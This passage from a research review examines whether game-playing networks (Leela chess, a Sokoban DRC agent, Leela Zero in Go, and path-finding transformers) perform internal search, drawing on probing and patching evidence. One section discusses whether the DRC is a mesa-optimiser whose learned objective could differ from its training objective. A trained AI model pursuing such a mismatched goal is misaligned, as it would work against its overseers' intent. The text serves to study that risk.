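Cruz's ablations of L12H12 also suggest that Leela treats the lines separately. In the two-line puzzles, the head carries information from each line's 3rd-move square to that line's own 1st-move square, with no significant links across lines. Cruz found cross-links only in handcrafted positions where two different first moves each lead to mate in two. The Lichess puzzles seemed to contain no such position with the right pattern of squares, so Leela may never have been trained on one. In one of the handcrafted positions, Leela chose neither mate. After Cruz changed the position to discourage the rook moves Leela had preferred, it favoured the mating moves and the head's links became much stronger. Cruz thinks the cross-links may be a sign that Leela evaluates several winning lines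 together. But a few artificial positions are weak evidence for this, and since both mates attack the same king, a square that matters to one line may matter to the other even if Leela doesn't compare them.

In ten further puzzles, two different 3rd moves give mate after the same first move. Both mates added to the network's support for the first move, though head L12H12 contributed little. An exact search would take the better of the two follow-ups, so a second mate would add nothing. A collection of heuristics would add up the evidence from both mates. A search with uncertain estimates would in effect do the same, because a second possible mate makes it more likely that at least one works.

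### A test with composed problems

In September 2024, the forum reader who had proposed the motif explanation tried a different test, comparing Leela's choice of move with its estimate of the winning chances. If Leela finds the first move of a mating combination by calculating the mate, it should also rate the position as winning, whereas its estimate may stay low if it only recognises a typical first move.

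The reader collected 193,704 problems from the website of the Schwalbe, a German association for chess composition. Composers design such problems to be hard to guess, and their positions don't look like those in normal games. After removing problems with invented rules and checking solutions with Stockfish, the reader had 54,424 left. In many, White wins easily and the task is only to find the fastest mate, which Leela was not trained to do, so the reader kept the 1,895 with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

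Leela ranked the right first move highest in slightly more than half of the problems. It did better on long mates than on short ones, even though longer calculations should be harder. Its estimated chance of winning averaged around 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and around 30% in those it failed. In solved problems where White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to zero. The reader concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles, but granted that a general look-ahead might occasionally contribute.

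The effect of length is weak evidence, because the reader also suggests that composers of short mates make the first move more surprising, since they have fewer later moves in which to be inventive. An estimate of 40% is compatible with some calculation, because a low estimate can reflect how often Leela would later miss the win, as in the forgotten puzzles. The positions with a large material deficit are harder to explain this way, because Leela ranked the winning move first even though its evaluation showed almost no sign that the move wins.

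Jenner replied that the problems are probably too hard for Leela, which often gets the first move right because it is natural, without having seen why it works. Jenner and colleagues had discarded puzzles that a weak network solves for this reason. The reader had considered such a filter but expected the objection that it selects positions this kind of network is bad at. Each choice of puzzles favours one side, since the filtered Lichess puzzles are those in which Leela can follow the whole line, while the compositions include many in which it can't. In the positions that Jenner and colleagues selected, both of Leela's outputs do depend on the square of the third move.

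The two disagreed about what a learned search would look like. The reader argued that a network which learns a search algorithm needs less stored knowledge, so at some point in training it should start to discard patterns and rely on the algorithm. Small networks sometimes do this on toy tasks, but the reader thought Leela never reached that point. Jenner agreed that most of Leela's parameters probably store patterns, but saw no single turning point between a lookup table and an exhaustive search without heuristics. The reader also suggested retraining Leela on help mates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead algorithm should transfer to these problems, where knowledge of ordinary tactics would help little. Jenner expected Leela to learn them faster than a new network would, but mostly through something closer to pattern recognition, so the experiment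 might not settle the disagreement.

### The dispute over Sokoban

Researchers can watch routes form in the DRC but still disagree about whether it searches. Bush and colleagues describe a parallelised bidirectional search that evaluates its plans. They infer that it evaluates them from examples in which the decoded plan changes to a longer route or to a different goal for a box. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) state, with low confidence, that the DRC does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value.

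The first of their two reasons comes from probes trained to predict the DRC's own estimate of future reward. Probes that read the whole board predicted it almost perfectly, explaining 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance depending on the layer, while probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%. If the network stored a value for each candidate plan, the single-square readings might have differed between routes, but the researchers inspected them and saw no such pattern. They suspect that the whole-board probes just count the squares the agent is going to step on.

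The value probes did not find separate values for separate plans. This is weak evidence against such values, because the training labels contained only one number per position, the estimate for what the network predicted would happen. Those labels could not train a probe to read the value of a route the network was about to reject.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the DRC with an A* program whose heuristic adds up each box's distance to its nearest goal. They counted how many positions A* examined to solve each level. If the DRC searched in a similar way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* examined more positions. The paper's main text reports no correlation, though an appendix caption mentions a weak one. The researchers point out that the DRC might search with a different heuristic.

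A* examines positions one after another, so its running time grows with the number of positions. A network that extends routes all over the board at once would need time in proportion to the length of the routes, however many it covered, and levels that needed more thinking did have longer solutions. The A* result therefore counts against a search that examines positions one by one, but not against the parallel search that Bush and colleagues describe.

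Later work has largely settled the factual part of the disagreement. In 2024 the researchers had seen the network replace one plan with another, but they had not found two plans present at the same time or a mechanism for deciding between them. In the path-channels paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found both in the same trained network. Two routes for one box were active together, and the stronger direction suppressed the weaker through the network's kernels. The earlier probes could easily have missed this because they assigned a single direction to each square, so they could show only the leading candidate where two routes diverged.

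Whether anything in the network "evaluates" the routes depends mostly on the definition. The activation that determines which route survives counts as an evaluation if the term covers any score that tracks success. It does not predict reward, because it does not depend on a route's length. The 2024 statement therefore remains true if "value" means expected reward.

"Bidirectional search" is also only a loose description of what the DRC does. Classical bidirectional search keeps two growing sets of complete game states, one reachable from the start and one from which the goal is reachable, and finds a solution when the sets share a state. An empty 8 × 8 board with four identical boxes and an agent has about 38 million such states (635,376 placements of the boxes times 60 of the agent). Each of the DRC's routes, by contrast, is a series of squares for one box. When two segments of a route meet,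 that box has a path to a goal, but the path may still block another box.

Both teams therefore describe much the same process. The evidence shows competition between routes for a single box. Neither team has tested whether the networks also choose between complete solutions, each with its own assignment of boxes to goals and its own order of pushes.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Disputes of this kind partly reflect a choice of only two labels. Beren Millidge's 2022 post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* sets out the distinction behind them, which comes from statistical inference. A direct optimiser solves each problem as it arrives. Given a situation x and a measure U of how good an answer z is, it computes

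z*(x) = the z that maximises U(z, x)

An amortised optimiser instead learns from past problems x₁, x₂, … and their solutions z₁, z₂, … It adjusts the parameters φ of a function f to minimise the total error

Σ L(f(xᵢ; φ), zᵢ)

and answers a new problem by computing f(x; φ). Gathering the solutions and fitting the function is expensive, but each later answer is cheap, so the initial cost is spread, or amortised, over many uses.

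The two kinds should respond differently to extra computing time and data. A direct optimiser improves with more computing time and in the limit finds the best answer, so a chess program of this kind needs only the rules and enough time. An amortised chess program needs millions of example games, and its performance depends on how well the learned function generalises. With unlimited computation, it would only model the solutions in its data more exactly. Many systems combine the two, including the complete Leela engine, whose tree search starts from the network's amortised estimates.

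Both networks are amortised in the way they were trained. Leela's policy fits the second formula almost literally, with the search's visit shares as the solutions. The DRC had no stored solutions, but Millidge also counts model-free reinforcement learning as amortised, because reward shapes the policy only during training and the trained network doesn't use it. This training doesn't determine what the networks compute, because the function f can itself contain a step-by-step procedure for solving problems, if that is the best way to fit the training data.

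Millidge thought that present architectures make a powerful procedure of this kind unlikely, because their computation has a fixed length and lacks the loops and branching of a tree search. This argument applies more to Leela than to the DRC. Leela's fifteen layers limit how many dependent steps it can perform in a row, though not how many moves it can assess in parallel. The DRC has a loop and uses it, but its gains from extra time stop after a few steps and then slightly reverse, whereas a direct optimiser would keep improving until it solved the level.

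### The four components of search

The list of components in the path-channels paper gives a more detailed test than either label.

| Component | Leela's network | DRC |
|---|---|---|
| States | The present board and the squares where later moves land | The present board and a separate route for each box |
| Transition model | Heads that follow how a piece moves, even from a square it has yet to reach | Kernels that extend routes, with signals that stop them at walls and goals |
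| Heuristic | Not identified | Straight extensions before turns; what else steers the routes is unknown |
| Value function | A score for each first move that partly depends on its continuation | Activation strength, which decides between directions |

Neither network is known to represent a complete future position. Jenner recalls that the Leela team first planned to probe for future boards but had trouble deciding what to look for. A network might represent the most likely future position, the probability of each plausible one, or the position that would follow a particular move, and a linear probe trained for one of these could miss the others. Whether a network represents complete positions matters because a capture in the middle of a line changes what is possible afterwards. A network that tracks only the squares of future moves has to account for such changes piecemeal.

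The missing heuristic is less of a problem. A program that examines one position at a time needs a way to choose the next one, but a network that updates the whole board at once can often avoid that choice. The evidence on values is weaker for both networks. Leela scores first moves as part of its ordinary output, but researchers have not isolated a separate evaluation of the position at the end of a line. The DRC's activation strengths come closer to being values, because researchers have observed them determining which of two routes the network takes and have changed the outcome by editing them.

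### A procedure made of local rules

An old method for finding the shortest path on a grid shows why it can be so hard to say whether a network compares alternatives. Write 0 on the goal and a very large number on every other square. Then, in each round, replace the number on every open square except the goal by

d(s) = 1 + the smallest d among the neighbours of s

The correct distances spread outwards from the goal one step per round, and an agent that always steps to the neighbour with the smallest number takes a shortest path. On an empty 8 × 8 board there are 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners, and the method finds one of them in 14 rounds without listing routes and comparing them. At each square it compares only the four neighbours, but because each neighbour's number gives the shortest distance from there to the goal, these local comparisons give the same result as comparing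 all the routes.

A network that had learned this rule would compute a new plan for each board instead of storing answers to particular levels. It would use extra time until the wave arrived, and it would work on boards it had never seen. It would therefore be misleading to call it an amortised policy, in the sense of a direct mapping from positions to moves. But it would not meet a definition of search that requires explicit competing plans, although computer scientists classify closely related methods as search.

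The DRC is an intermediate case. It learned an iterative procedure in which local rules extend, weaken and select routes. Unlike the grid method, it carries strengths rather than distances, so it isn't guaranteed to find the shortest route. But it sometimes holds two distinct routes for a box and suppresses one, which the grid method does not do. On a generous reading, the DRC meets the 2024 definition by Taufeeque and colleagues for the path of a single box, because that definition allows partial plans and rough evaluation.

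The evidence suggests, though, that the agent does not compare complete solutions to a level. An appendix to the same 2024 paper shows a level in which the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same goal. The researchers relate this to Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem for planners that pursue each part of a goal separately and find that achieving one part undoes another. Each box has a workable route to that goal, so rules that treat boxes one at a time would not detect the conflict. A process that compared complete solutions would reject this one because it leaves another goal empty. This is only one level, however, and the DRC solves most levels in which boxes compete for goals, so some part of the network must usually coordinate them. Analysis of the weights has not yet explained how.

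### Is the DRC a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues draw a larger conclusion from the path channels, writing that their work answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) for a model that is itself an optimiser and was produced by training, which is also an optimisation process. They count a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. The worry is that this objective may differ from the one used in training, so that a capable system pursues the wrong goal.

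The case for the DRC rests on its planning process and on the path activations as a learned value function. These activations leave out the per-step training penalty, which the paper describes as a harmless example of the kind of mismatch Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. The paper sets aside earlier claims about language-model-style networks that perform linear regression internally, because fitting a line is not agent behaviour.

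The DRC clearly meets part of the definition, since training produced a process that constructs plans and selects among them. It meets the search requirement only in the limited sense just described. The requirement of an explicit objective is harder to meet. The network marks where the goals are, but these marks describe the level, not the aim of getting boxes onto the goals. That aim is built into the kernels that start routes at goals and the signals that end them at walls, and no known part of the network represents it separately from the procedure that carries it out.

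The missing step penalty can also be read as evidence against the claim. The DRC tends to take short routes because of how fast activation spreads, and no score inside the network represents this tendency. If much of what looks like a preference comes from the way activation spreads, then the path activations are an incomplete guide to what the network will pursue, and "objective" may be the wrong word for them.

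Jenner applies a stricter test to Leela, which is whether it has a general search procedure with a compact objective that could, in principle, be swapped for another. The usual safety concerns about learned search apply to procedures of this kind. Jenner's team did not look for one, but Jenner thinks it quite unlikely that Leela has one, and notes that Leela could search using chess-specific rules without representing the aim of winning anywhere. The same test would be informative for the DRC. Researchers could write the activation that normally starts a route at a goal onto an ordinary floor square, remove it from the real goals, and see whether the agent delivers boxes to that square. If it did, that would show that the planner accepts an arbitrary destination, which is part of what a replaceable objective requires. It would not show whether the planner could serve a different aim, such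 as keeping boxes apart.

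## Evidence from other architectures and games

The findings so far come from two networks whose internal layout mirrors the board. Researchers can use this layout to tell where to look for a future move, and it may also make look-ahead easier to learn. Studies of other networks give some idea of how much the results depend on this layout, the number of layers and the DRC's recurrence.

### Sokoban agents with more and less recurrence

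Bush and colleagues repeated their tests on two DRCs that, like DRC(3,3), perform nine layers of serial computation per game step. DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times, and DRC(9,1) runs nine different layers once. After 100 million training steps, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. The main agent, DRC(3,3), solved 97.3% after 250 million steps.

Probes could decode plans from both agents, the plans became more accurate during thinking steps, and edits sent the agents down the long route in the handcrafted levels. In DRC(9,1), box routes were easy to read only in layers 6 to 8, and agent routes only in layers 8 and 9. Edits to box routes worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. By layer 8, the network may have already used the box routes to determine the agent's movements.

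Five thinking steps gave DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) 45 extra layers of serial computation each. DRC(9,1) then solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels, but DRC(1,9) solved only 0.8% more, which could be chance. Over those steps, the plans decoded from DRC(1,9) still came to match its later behaviour more closely.

Taufeeque and colleagues examined a smaller agent, DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs one tick per step. Their probe predicted box directions with an F1 of 72.3% on medium levels, and was better at near moves than distant ones. Plans still improved during thinking steps. The agent paces in cycles, and thinking steps removed more than 60% of these, compared with about 75% of early cycles for DRC(3,3). Unlike DRC(3,3), however, it could not solve levels with longer solutions when given more thinking steps.

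### Agents without memory

A ResNet keeps no memory from one step to the next, so neither thinking steps nor pacing can help it. If it always takes its most probable action, it will act the same way each time it returns to the same position, so a single cycle would repeat until time ran out.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a nine-block ResNet with more than twice as many parameters as DRC(3,3). It solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for the DRC. A probe that read all its layers predicted box directions with an F1 of 84.5%, while probes on single layers improved over the first four layers and peaked at 63.9%. Different layers may hold different parts of the plan, though a probe with 1,024 inputs per square can also compute more of the prediction itself. The plan did not improve as an episode went on, as expected of a network with no memory between steps. The paper's introduction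 describes this plan as causal, but its appendix reports only decoding experiments.

Bush and colleagues did intervene on a different ResNet, which had 24 blocks. Its box routes became easier to decode until about layer 10 and its agent routes until about layer 16, which is consistent with the DRC planning for boxes first. In one example, the network initially routes two boxes to the same goal, then reroutes one of them a few layers later.

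Edits to this ResNet worked very well at the first layer, although the probes were more accurate at later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms an initial plan at the first layer and then refines it. But that layer is so close to the input that marking the short route as "never" might have the same effect as drawing a wall across it. The edit would then change the network's representation of the board rather than its plan.

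The table shows which findings carry over from DRC(3,3) on Sokoban.

| Agent | Future moves decodable | Plan improves with computation | Edits redirect the agent | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | Yes | Yes, over ticks | Yes | Not reported |
| DRC(9,1) | Yes, in later layers | Yes, over steps | Yes | Not reported |
| DRC(1,1) | Yes, mainly near moves | Yes, over steps | Not reported | Yes |
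| ResNet, 9 blocks | Yes | Only across layers | Not reported | No |
| ResNet, 24 blocks | Yes | Only across layers | Yes | Not reported |

A network can therefore form a plan without recurrence if it has enough layers. Recurrence lets the network keep the plan and continue working on it at the next step.

However, recurrence does not guarantee gradual improvement. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent network for puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes, has 27 million parameters in two transformer modules that update their states repeatedly (*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, 2026). *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that these updates do not steadily refine the answer. Even when the model solved a puzzle, most intermediate steps made little progress because its state stayed near a false fixed point, a wrong state that further updates barely change.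 Giving the model several attempts at the same puzzle made it much more accurate, and the paper concludes that the model's method is closer to guessing than to reasoning. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) found that the model's internal states change most in the early steps, with the sharpest drop after the first step on mazes.

The difference from the DRC may arise partly because attention can connect distant squares directly, so a looped transformer has less need than a convolutional network to build its answer step by step.

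### Mini PacMan

In Sokoban, nothing moves unless the agent moves it. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the agent as it collects food in a 13 × 13 maze. Eating a pill makes the ghosts flee for 20 turns, during which the agent can eat them.

Probing for the label that worked in Sokoban, the direction from which the agent will next enter each square, revealed little evidence of a plan. One likely reason is that the maze refills with food whenever the agent clears it, so the agent will eventually return to most squares. After some experimentation, the researchers found that probes did better when the label covered only the next 16 steps. Single-square probes could predict whether the agent would visit a square in that time, but predicting the direction too required information from the surrounding squares.

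In the examples shown, the decoded routes are connected and often lead to a pill or an edible ghost. The agent also rewrites large parts of its plan, more than in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues think their label only correlates with what the network represents. They did not edit the plans, and they chose the label after the first one failed, so this is much weaker evidence than the Sokoban results.

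### A transformer that climbs a tree

The clearest case of a step-by-step procedure in a transformer comes from a much simpler task. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters. The network receives a shuffled list of the connections in a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root (the node at the top), and must output the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it found the whole path in 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

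Suppose node 1 is the root and leads to nodes 2 and 3, node 2 leads to 4 and 5, and node 5 leads to 6 and 7, which is the goal. The network would have to choose between two branches at each step down from the root, but going up from the goal involves no choices because each node has only one parent. Node 7 comes from 5, 5 from 2, and 2 from 1, so the first step from the root is to node 2.

The first layer copies each parent's identity onto the token for its child. A probe on that token recovered the whole connection with an F1 of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before the layer. The network also copies the goal to the last token, where it makes its prediction. In each later layer, an attention head finds the connection that leads to the node the network has reached and copies that node's parent, moving up one level. Because the first layer is used for preparation, the remaining five can climb at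 most five levels.

To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from a different input that should mean the same thing. If a head in layer 4 only records the node three levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. They measured how much of the network's performance survived the swap:

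(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L_model is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swap, and L_random is the loss from uniform guessing. A result of 1 means the swap left the loss unchanged, and the result was close to 1 for paths of up to five steps. This test is stricter than ordinary patching because it checks what the activation represents as well as whether it affects the output.

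For longer paths, the network uses tokens whose content it no longer needs, such as commas, as working memory. At these tokens, it traces path segments upward from other nodes in parallel, and the last layers join them. For example, a segment from A through E to B and another from B through C to the goal combine into a route from A to the goal. Replacing the activations on these tokens had no effect on paths of up to four steps, almost none at five, and a substantial effect beyond that.

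When neither method reaches far enough, the network uses a heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children of their own, because the others are dead ends. Since the same network has an exact procedure for short problems and a heuristic for the rest, the question of whether a network searches may not have a single answer.

Later studies found that other path-finding transformers work differently. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (December 2024) describes one that stores, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it, and merges these sets layer by layer. If each merge doubles the distance covered, five layers could span 2⁵ = 32 steps instead of five. The transformers still struggled on larger graphs, regardless of model size and even when they could write out intermediate steps. More depth makes longer look-ahead possible, but transformers may not learn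 the procedure in training. *Spectral Journey* (2025) reports a network that finds shortest paths by comparing distances between its learned representations of connections, without moving one level per layer.

The tree result shows that a transformer can learn to chain steps within a single pass, but it is weaker evidence about chess. A tree has only one path to the goal, so the network never has to compare two that work. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) makes a similar point, that finding paths in trees requires little genuine search. The goal is also given in the input, whereas a chess player has to discover which final positions are worth aiming for and allow for an opponent's replies. Training on trees also gives the network more incentive to learn an exact procedure, because every tree is new and its connections come in random order, so remembered patterns help little.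 Chess patterns recur from game to game, and a network that recognises them can play well without such a procedure.

### Ladders in Go

An earlier study, Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), looked for an internal search procedure in Leela Zero, a 47-million-parameter open-source copy of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. A Go network with such a procedure should be able to follow long forced sequences. Like the chess network, Leela Zero learned to imitate the results of MCTS, but it is a convolutional network with 40 blocks.

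In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to do this on every turn, and the defender can only extend the group by one stone at a time. The stones form a staircase across the board until the defender runs out of room at the edge. If one of the defender's other stones, called a ladder breaker, is already in the way, the group can connect to it and escape. Whether the attacker should continue therefore depends on whether there is a ladder breaker.

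Du built 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether they contained a breaker. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then took activations from the positions with a breaker and patched them into the positions without one. Patching a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full effect, measured in log probability. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. The two typical log probabilities are −0.925 and −3.375, so patching channel 118 gives

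−0.925 − 0.799 × 2.450 ≈ −2.88

which corresponds to a probability of about 5.6%.

The timing suggests that the network doesn't play out the ladder. Each block contains two 3 × 3 convolutions, so information can travel only two points per block. In one of Du's examples, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the ladder, and channel 118 responds about as soon as it could arrive. A ladder crossing the same distance takes more than a dozen turns, so a network that simulated one turn per layer would respond later.

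Channel 118 also responded almost identically when Du moved a stone to remove the ladder. It seems to detect a stone in a certain direction, while other parts of the network determine whether that stone matters to a ladder. Because a ladder's path is fixed, this geometric check gives the same answer as following the moves. Leela Zero was also much worse at judging ladders that started out shorter or longer than those in the main experiment, which suggests a learned shortcut. However, Du did not probe for individual future moves and could trace only part of how channel 118 forms, so the network may still do some stepwise computation.

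A Go player who commented on the post pointed to positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is one move from capture. The commenter takes this as a sign that such networks learn layers of heuristics instead of a general counting algorithm. Opponents can exploit a related weakness by building a large ring of stones, and this cyclic attack works against several superhuman Go programs. *Adversarial policies in Go* identifies convolution, which all these programs used, as a suspected cause and tests this with a transformer trained to play at nearly superhuman strength with search. The transformer remained vulnerable, so convolution alone does not explain the weakness.

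### Networks not built around a board

The tree-climbing transformer has to assemble its map of the tree from a list, and transformers can do the same for mazes. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) found features that represent connections between a maze's cells, and switching on extra features made the network act as if those connections existed. This worked even for mazes with more connections than the network could handle as ordinary input. A network therefore doesn't need a board-shaped design to represent space. The connections determine which routes are possible, but these experiments do not show that the network represents the route it will take.

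The newest chess evidence comes from *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), which describes an image generator that receives a picture of the board and draws its move on it. The model was trained to draw only its own next move. The researchers trained a simple probe, shared by all squares, to find the squares involved in two later moves, including the opponent's reply, and tested it on 3,679 puzzles. The probe did better with the model than with any of four alternative inputs, including one that described the board and the correct first move.

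That comparison is stricter than the raw-board control in Sokoban because it accounts for replies that are easy to guess once the first move is known. The result suggests that a network can represent future chess moves without an architecture designed for chess, although a picture of the board still gives every square a fixed place. The probe results alone do not show that the model uses those future moves to choose its own move.

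Researchers have mainly tested the behaviour of chess transformers that learned from Stockfish's evaluations. Mészáros and colleagues found that their network did worse at Chess960 than programs with explicit search, but that the gap was smaller when it played people on Lichess. This measures how well the network's skill transfers, but patching the activations at the squares of future moves, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela, would test look-ahead more directly.
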